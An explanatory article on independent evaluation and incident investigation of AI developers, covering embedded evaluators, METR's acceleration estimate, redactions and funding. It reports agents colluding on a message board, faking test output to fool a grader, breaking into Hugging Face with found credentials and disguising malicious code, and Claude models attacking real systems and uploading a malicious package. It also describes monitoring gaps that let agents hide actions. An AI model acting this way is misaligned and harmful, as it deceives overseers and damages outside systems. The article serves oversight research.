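Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio started in this tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to remove certain information, but they can publicly dispute the removal. METR, the only evaluator in the highest tier, has similar publication rights and much wider access. Anthropic's agreement with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, was still at an early stage in October.

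These rights are new even for METR. Five days after the announcement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Readers of a review from inside Anthropic therefore need to know who wrote it and under which terms.

### OpenAI and the other developers

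OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised in September to give independent evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI had already tried a smaller version from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring of internal agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

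The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a potential way for Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with the user's full permissions. OpenAI later told the evaluators that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not checked the fixes. OpenAI was expanding the monitoring during the exercise, and the findings apply to the system as it stood on or before 21 July.

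OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. Customers and regulators could learn from the summary that the monitoring had serious gaps, but they could not judge how likely an agent was to find them. The pilot's terms were much more restrictive than those Anthropic later gave METR. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

Support at other companies consists mostly of promises. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded assessment. Under a voluntary White House accord in September, six companies including Google, Meta and xAI pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the pledge does not require them to let anyone into their offices.

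### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's progress illustrates what outsiders can learn from a company's internal data. The study overlapped with the start of the embedded arrangement, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said it "began well before and is separate from" that arrangement, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The terms also differed, in that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), not just information in narrowly defined categories.

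METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. If AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning. METR devoted the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the question and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A German translation of METR's summary, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, lists the data Anthropic supplied, including figures on the main stages of training and the computing power used in each, test results for internal models, and forecasts for future ones.

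The main estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

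The result also depends on METR's method. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR's overall estimate of roughly a doubling, with its wider range of 1.3 to 3, is a judgement based on all the evidence, and team members disagreed. The estimate compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and applies only to well-specified tasks, so progress in messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look like an acceleration. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent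 months.

Attributing the acceleration to AI was harder than measuring it. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply started to increase its training computing power faster. METR's figure of about 80% for AI's current contribution is a guess. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

METR gave little weight to the staff polls that reported 12-fold gains, double what staff had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. The answers took little effort, and a large gain on some tasks can have a much smaller effect on a whole project. If AI made half of the work in a 100-hour project 12 times as fast but did not help with the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the project would still take about 54 hours, a speedup of less than two times. A 12-fold gain on some tasks is therefore compatible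 with METR's overall estimate but does little to confirm it.

METR found no convincing evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would halt progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding. The evidence on the current pace of progress is better, though readers have to trust METR on the parts that Anthropic redacted.

### The comparison with bank examiners

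Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. Both groups work inside the company, see confidential records and can notice when something changes. Banking also offers practical precedents. Banks inspected by the European Central Bank have to provide a lockable office and workstations, and the inspectors have read-only access to the relevant systems.

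Evaluators working inside AI developers have less power than bank examiners. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot send them away. METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Experts have told Reuters they worry about evaluators' independence when Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Bank examiners also have established rules to apply, whereas AI evaluators are still working out what counts as safe practice.

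Embedded evaluators may tell the public more than bank regulators do. Bank regulators usually keep examination findings confidential because they can act on them directly. METR has no such authority, so its influence depends largely on publication and on Anthropic's willingness to listen. Evaluators who could neither publish nor compel changes would offer the public very little.

In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised, which discourages them from going easy on a future employer. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar *cooling-off period* for AI evaluators, but mainly to stop them from taking a developer's secrets to a competitor. An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer may be just as serious a problem, so a good agreement would cover both.

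### The objections to embedded assessment

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. Large banks get teams of examiners, with decades of experience to draw on. Krell expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and fears that people will mistake findings from the few areas it reaches for assurance about the whole company.

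METR's study of Anthropic's progress took two and a half people 11 weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, on one set of questions. At that rate, six people doing nothing else could complete about ten studies a year. Charnock and colleagues want reports on three areas at least every quarter, which means at least 12 reviews a year if each report treats every area afresh. Some reviews will be quicker than METR's study, but a team of six would have little time left for incidents or unforeseen problems.

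A small team can still find serious faults, as two researchers did at OpenAI in three weeks, but it can't show that few remain. It is therefore more reliable to have six people test specific claims, such as whether monitoring covers the agents with the most dangerous permissions, and publish a list of what they did not examine. Charnock and colleagues expect demand to bring more evaluators into the field over time and suggest that several organisations may need to work together.

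Developers worry more about their secrets when evaluators work in their offices. Evaluators may overhear conversations or see a screen they were not supposed to see, and could later take what they learned to a rival. Besides the usual precautions, such as company devices and activity logs, Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting, escorts and offices away from unrelated work. They point out that an evaluator bound by a cooling-off period could be less of a risk in some respects than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

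These precautions can hinder the assessment. An escort makes a leak less likely, but staff may not mention a safety problem in front of a colleague. Charnock and colleagues recognise that employees may tell on-site evaluators about concerns they have not raised with management. They treat this partly as a risk to the developer, but it is also one of the best reasons to have evaluators there. A developer could escort evaluators near sensitive equipment and still let them interview staff alone.

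A developer may also fear what the evaluators will find, because their notes could become evidence in a lawsuit. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. As long as assessment is voluntary, a developer that lets evaluators in takes on a risk that a more secretive rival avoids. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers mostly have to accept this risk, because an assessment that could never embarrass anyone would provide no assurance. They mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication, but those would weaken the assurance for the same reason.

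Finally, embedding evaluators takes time, because developers have to vet them, prepare equipment and take engineers away from other work to answer questions. Much of this resembles what developers already do for new employees, and an incident can cause far more disruption. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Avoiding such disruption is a reason to embed evaluators only if they prevent incidents, and nobody has yet measured whether they do.

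Evaluators' time may be the tighter limit, because few organisations can do this work. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may have to move staff away from research and pre-release testing. If METR and its peers place most of their staff inside two or three developers, other companies' models could get less outside testing than they do now.

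## Investigating incidents after they happen

If a coding agent deletes a customer's database, investigators need to find out what instructions the agent had, what it did, why nothing stopped it, and whether the repair will work. In a full inquiry, they preserve the records, build a timeline, select and read transcripts, interview staff, examine how the model was trained and the conditions it worked in, and rerun the situation if possible. They then work out the causes, recommend changes, and check that the changes worked.

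The best-documented outside inquiry into an AI incident concerns the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what OpenAI's agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them under contract. Anthropic has studied four break-ins by its own models and has agreed to let METR investigate them.

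### Preserving the evidence

Many systems delete old logs automatically, and engineers may destroy evidence while repairing a fault. On 4 July, a week before the attack on Hugging Face, heavy use by agents caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's security staff began to investigate, and on 6 July the company switched to a fresh copy of the system. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI attested that the switch erased the messages agents had been leaving for one another in the old system. Engineers should copy a compromised system before replacing it.

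Agents may also alter the records. By the time OpenAI copied the agents' later messages on 20 July, agents had gained administrator control over computers running the system that held those messages. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had materially changed the messages but could not rule it out. Developers should therefore keep a log of each agent's actions somewhere no agent can write to.

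Outsiders can preserve their own evidence only if someone tells them about the incident. In a case involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the access happened in June 2026 and was discovered in August. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the access and at least ten days after the discovery. A government that doesn't know about an intrusion can't search its logs for it, warn people or close the route the intruder used. By the time the Australian government knew, any logs it kept for only 60 days would already have been deleted.

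Investigators can give early notice of an incident before they have fully explained it. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* reports that the UK AI Security Institute lost control of models during its own tests in late July and published a 35-page report within a week of discovering the problem.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI and METR agreed on the terms of their inquiry on 29 July, more than two weeks after the attack ended. Charnock and colleagues argue that agreeing on access before an incident, or already having evaluators embedded, would let investigators start sooner. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six in total, returning twice in August after noting gaps in the data in their drafts.

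OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who helped them understand how the company had assembled the data.

The choice of transcripts can determine what an inquiry finds. OpenAI's first set, about 285 transcripts, came from a search for signs of the intrusion, so agents that took part in the attack were probably over-represented. The company later supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, whether or not they attacked anyone. Some of these were already in the first set. The investigators checked the collection by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection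 accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

The transcripts did not show when each action took place, so the investigators had to estimate the times to build a timeline. They checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had recovered the exact time.

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into software using a specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately, but on 8 July some found a way to exchange messages, and about 1,200 eventually joined in. Many had impossible exercises, and they worked together on ways to cheat. They also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, because they expected a grader to read them. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked output, all of it in small tests.

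The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the grader worked, not to steal answers. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and about 700 agents joined the attack on 11 July. Many stopped abruptly early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. The effort was unnecessary even for cheating, because the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they got them.

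Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, though about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. It made serious mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Its analysis also tended to reflect the point of view of the agents it was studying. When one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, GPT-5.6 Sol did not plainly identify this as deception. Wijk called its analysis "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

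The investigators spot-checked the model's work but could not rule out that it had lied to them. Having another developer's model read the transcripts too would reduce that risk, if OpenAI allowed it.

The evidence about who sent messages, and roughly how many, is stronger than the evidence about motives, which depends on both the agents' written reasoning and another model's interpretation of it. The investigators could not test their explanations on the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also had to ask OpenAI for any data from its infrastructure instead of searching for it themselves.

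### OpenAI's account of the same events

OpenAI published a 38-page report at the same time as METR's 91-page one. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's covered the whole two-month episode in less depth, while METR's concentrated on the week of the attack. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. At some point they obtained credentials that exposed some of the company's internal data to the public internet.

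METR's investigation did not cover these wider events or the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI also drew on METR's findings, so agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation. METR's report is the better source on how the agents behaved that week, but it does not independently verify OpenAI's account of the rest of the episode.

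### Separating causes from contributing factors

Investigators can test a possible cause by asking whether the incident would have happened without it. In Anthropic's four incidents, a misconfiguration had connected Claude models to the internet during hacking tests, though the models had been told they had no access. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The misconfiguration was therefore a necessary cause, but it does not explain why the models attacked outsiders once they were online.

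In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. During the incident, the model clearly identified new evidence as coming from the real internet in about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, they judged 79% of it to be real.

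Anthropic also reran the incident from chosen points in the transcript, changing what the model saw. In one set of reruns, researchers added signs that the system was real just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan about 45% of the time with or without the signs. When a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

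A reminder to stay within the task also helped, but its effect weakened quickly. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the most recent text in its context, and in 40% when it had taken three more turns since. A warning at the start of a long task may therefore have little effect. A control that blocks the action itself would not depend on the model following a warning.

Reruns can also show that a good outcome was lucky. An unreleased Anthropic research model stopped its attack after realising that its target was real. When researchers reran the episode, the model usually continued the attack. Someone who had only the timeline might have concluded that the model could be trusted to stop.

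The reruns started from transcripts in which the model might already have misbehaved, and another Claude model invented some of the responses from the outside world. Comparisons between reruns are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

The test setup contributed to the Hugging Face attack. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into using the specified flaw, which gave many agents a reason to cheat. OpenAI also ran huge numbers of agents at once, some for several days, so they had time to organise. But agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, so impossible targets do not fully explain the attack.

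One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in some cases, which could be why so many accepted assignments from the message board. METR could not follow this up because training was outside its scope. Anthropic did examine its own models' training but found no single root cause.

### METR's inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it broader access than it had at OpenAI. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it.

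While preparing for the inquiry in August, Anthropic assembled transcripts for METR and found a set that its first search had missed, which revealed the fourth incident. The incident had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months, despite a company-wide review, according to The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing*.

METR does not appear to have published findings from this inquiry as of December 2026. Its November report on the pace of Anthropic's research was a separate project, as The Indian Express notes. The public explanation of these incidents therefore comes largely from Anthropic. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can at least check its interpretation of the most serious case.

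### Recommendations and follow-up

A recommendation is useful if it includes the cause it addresses, who is responsible for carrying it out, and a test of whether it worked. If a coding agent deleted a database because it had a password it didn't need, the developer should remove the agent's access to that password and then check that the agent can't get it another way. A recommendation to "improve oversight" would be too vague for a later investigator to check.

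Anthropic tested whether its newer safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Without this test, Anthropic might have relied on a safeguard that would fail in the most serious case.

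The company also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the results do not establish what they would do on the real internet.

### Comparison with air-accident investigation

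Air-accident investigators have clearer powers and purposes. Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the sole aim of an investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, can inspect wreckage, demand records and compel witnesses to testify, and an airline cannot restrict the questions it asks or the period it examines.

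Witnesses may hide mistakes if their statements could be used to punish them. Annex 13 therefore restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings for purposes other than the investigation, unless an authority decides that disclosure matters more than the harm it may do to future investigations. US law also keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Courts can still assign blame based on other evidence.

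The NTSB still needs help from the companies it investigates. Engineers from the airline and the aircraft's manufacturer take part, but lawyers and insurers are not allowed to. A similar arrangement could suit AI, because outsiders will often need the developer's staff to explain how a system works. The NTSB cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but it publishes them and tracks the responses.

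METR depends on invitations, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of discouraging future ones influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator with legal powers would not face the same pressure. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that reviewed major cyber incidents, could not compel anyone to give evidence. The Trump administration cut the board in January 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026).

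The comparison with aviation has limits too. People usually notice when an aircraft crashes, but an AI agent may break into a system without anyone realising. An investigator's legal powers are of little use until someone detects the incident and reports it, so those powers would work best alongside a duty to report. Air-accident inquiries often take a year or more, and a developer may replace an AI model in that time. Investigators of AI incidents would therefore need to publish urgent findings early and correct them later if necessary.

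### Why one inquiry cannot give a rate

Investigators study an incident because something went wrong and somebody noticed. They can show that such an event is possible and help explain it, but they can't show how often similar events occur. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or as 700 agents misbehaving, and neither number means much without knowing how many comparable agents behaved properly.

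An incident rate depends on which sessions are counted. In its July review, Anthropic found that six of 141,006 test runs were involved in break-ins, or about one in 23,500. After discovering the fourth incident, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and found no further case of similar severity. The total was then seven runs, or about one in 69 million. The rate fell almost 3,000-fold because the search covered different material, not because the models had become safer. Four of the seven runs were repeats of one test and attacked the same target, so they were not independent events.

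Collections of incidents don't solve the problem either. METR (2026) draws its collection from public reports, private reports from companies, and cases of models cheating in its own tests. More entries could mean that models are behaving worse or that companies are reporting more. Much also remains unpublished. Mother Jones relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models got past monitors or other safeguards, mostly without known harm. That number can't be converted to a rate without a count of the sessions searched.

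## Who pays evaluators and who controls what they publish

Evaluators can depend on the developers they assess to select them, pay them, give them access and let them publish. For example, an investigator who works out why a coding agent deleted a database may still need the developer's permission to tell anyone. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that the leading AI companies largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret the results.

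### How honest evaluators can produce biased results

An evaluator paid by a developer usually wants to be hired again. This can affect the result even if it never writes anything it believes to be false, because many judgements are close. Suppose an evaluator reads 1,000 of the coding agent's sessions. In 30 of them the agent clearly deleted files without permission, and in another 40 it deleted files when the user's instructions were ambiguous. The evaluator could defend any failure rate from 3% to 7%, and one that hopes for another contract may find the arguments for 3% more persuasive.

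Evaluators that refuse payment may still need access to the developer's next model. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Reuters reports that after the Hugging Face inquiry, METR and Redwood Research changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. OpenAI also redacted non-public information. The two organisations stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. However, readers of the final version cannot tell how much blunter the drafts were.

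Evaluators sometimes publicly criticise developers they depend on for access. In May, METR criticised the sample size, wording and framing of the staff survey behind Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic gave METR much wider access later in the year.

A developer's choice of evaluator can bias results even if it doesn't affect how any evaluator behaves. If five honest evaluators use different methods, they might find that the coding agent deletes files without permission in 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6% of sessions. A developer that hires the evaluator with the mildest methods will get the 2% figure. Developers can also choose evaluators that accept poor terms. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies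 "have all the bargaining power".

When developers block critical evaluations, the published ones give a biased picture as a group, even if each is accurate. Suppose evaluators complete ten reviews, four of them critical, and developers block two of the critical ones. Two of the eight published reviews will be critical, so the share of critical reviews will appear to be 25% when the true share is 40%.

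### The negotiations of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's position in its talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

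The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would make evaluations harder to staff, because the field has so few evaluators. Evaluators already take some precautions. METR, for example, restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models only by codename (METR, 2026).

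Precautions against leaks do not settle what an evaluator may publish. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, a new training method might make a model more capable but its reasoning harder to monitor. An evaluator could not fully explain the danger without describing the method.

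Anthropic was reported to have sought significant control, but the company said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

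Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. How much the evaluator can publish under such a contract depends on how it defines "confidential". A narrow definition could protect passwords and training methods, but one that also covered a safeguard's failure rate could let the company remove the main finding without vetoing the report.

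In September, evaluators published a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

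The next day, Anthropic announced an embedded arrangement with METR, under which Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR can publicly dispute the redactions, which gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, because readers are likely to trust a report less if the evaluator objects to what was removed. However, the redacted evidence stays secret even if METR's objection is justified.

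### What Anthropic removed from METR's November report

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's study of the company's progress. In return, METR kept the right under its transparency policy to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let it publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR told readers this at the start of the public version and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

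The redactions also limited how METR could report its more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The full description of the data METR had received was secret, so the public got a summary. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic also withheld a small amount of relevant information from METR as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the staff interviews.

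Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster. METR did not dispute that reason in its summary, but said the redactions prevent readers from weighing the evidence themselves or comparing it with evidence from other sources. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it as a whole. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal for such important questions.

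An evaluator with private access can still correct a misleading impression. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the speedup below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

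METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagrees about the company's early warning threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it. Anthropic had the same redaction rights over this review and did not remove the disagreement. This is good evidence that it did not use redactions simply to suppress criticism, but it doesn't show whether the missing evidence would make readers more or less worried.

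### The argument for publishing evidence

In September, Cotra argued for publishing evidence as well as verdicts, partly because developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to concentrate on producing evidence, which researchers could later use to develop shared safety standards.

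Developers could use the evidence to copy one another's safeguards. Cotra often talks to AI company researchers who read their competitors' papers and risk reports looking for safeguards to copy, but these documents seldom give enough practical detail for a company to build and test a safeguard on its own systems.

Publication would also bring in scientists who don't work for AI companies. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but stand to gain much less from rapid progress than company employees do. Cotra expects standards written with their help to strike a different balance between safety and speed.

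Finally, readers could tell a thorough evaluator from a careless or friendly one. Cotra accepts that readers will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not have to trust evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions. Cotra thinks METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came fairly close to this ideal, although METR did not publish its code or the prompts it gave the model that read the transcripts. METR acknowledged that its November report lacked this kind of transparency.

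On the day METR published, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to the criticism of the redactions. "We redacted a lot", he wrote in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic withheld exactly what was driving the acceleration because the information was commercially sensitive and because publishing it could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR.

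The second reason is a serious objection to Cotra's argument. Developers can copy a training method from a detailed report as easily as a safeguard. If an evaluator discovered that one unusual technique had doubled a company's rate of progress, publishing the technique could double the rate elsewhere. The objection is much weaker if the evaluator publishes only evidence of how fast the company is progressing, such as a chart of growth rates. That might encourage competitors, but they would not learn from it how the company achieved its progress.

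One of McCandlish's reasons for the redactions, keeping a roadmap secret, may protect the public. Another, keeping commercial information secret, protects Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares on the stock market. Readers cannot tell which reason applied to which redaction. Developers could label each redaction with its reason, and a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality rules could check the labels. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then see the evidence without publishing it, though every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

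### Donations, fees and pooled funds

METR relies mainly on donations but refuses them from employees of the leading AI companies. Its supporters include foundations, Britain's AI Security Institute and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU's AI Office. In August, METR's *Updates* announced that the organisation had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. An evaluator can therefore refuse developers' money and still grow, though less well-known organisations may find it harder to raise as much.

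Donors also have priorities. METR's mission concerns the risk that humanity loses control of AI, and people who care about that risk are likely to fund METR. Perhaps few donors want to pay for repeated tests of whether a coding agent deletes small companies' files. Kalkar and colleagues note that current plans for independent evaluation focus more on catastrophic risks than on AI systems in everyday use.

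METR is also not fully independent of developers, because they give it large amounts of free computing credit, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. An attacker who stole a METR key in March spent about $600,000 of this credit in three weeks, which shows how much it can be worth.

Developers can pay evaluators directly, which avoids the need to find donors and lets the supply of evaluators grow with demand. Kalkar and colleagues cite Anthropic's partnership with Accenture as an example of a developer commissioning and paying for its own evaluation. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is due to do the work. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies, so a harsh report from Faculty could cost it more than the evaluation fee. In October the companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report, so there is no evidence that this has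 influenced a result. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical".

Some safeguards would make paid evaluation more trustworthy. The developer could agree to a fixed fee for several years, so that one critical report would not immediately cost the evaluator its income. The evaluator could publish its parent company's total revenue from the developer. Neither would stop the developer from choosing a lenient evaluator at the start.

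A pooled fund could handle both the selection and payment of evaluators. Developers would pay into the fund at a rate set in advance, and an independent body would choose the evaluators and pay them. Kalkar and colleagues look for arrangements like this that would separate the payer from the evaluator without making taxpayers pay. The people who run the fund would have considerable power, and evaluators might try to please them instead of the developers. Those running the fund would therefore need to have no financial interest in the developers and to publish their reasons for choosing each evaluator.

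Public money frees evaluators from having to please a paying developer, but it makes them depend on the government. A government that promotes its AI industry may not welcome bad news about it. It can also withdraw support, as the Trump administration did when it cut the Cyber Safety Review Board.

None of these funding models guarantees access or freedom to publish. METR took no fee from Anthropic for its November report, and Anthropic still removed most of the key evidence.

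### What evaluators disclose

Few evaluators can avoid every tie to developers, so evaluators should at least disclose the ties they have. AEF-1, the voluntary standard, sets "minimum operating conditions" and includes questions about how an evaluation was done and about conflicts of interest. SecureBio disclosed that it had narrowed its assessment of OpenAI's Astra model. Without this disclosure, readers might have assumed the assessment was much fuller.

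Disclosures can cover personal ties as well as financial ones. METR has disclosed that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills a project needs against the potential for bias. Excluding everyone with such ties may not be practical. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably encountered the developers during their careers.

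Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a result but does not remove the bias. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, described transparency in the field as "quite poor overall". AEF-1 binds only the organisations that adopt it, so a developer can still hire an evaluator that has not adopted it.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on the developer's employees to speak openly. On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face inquiry.

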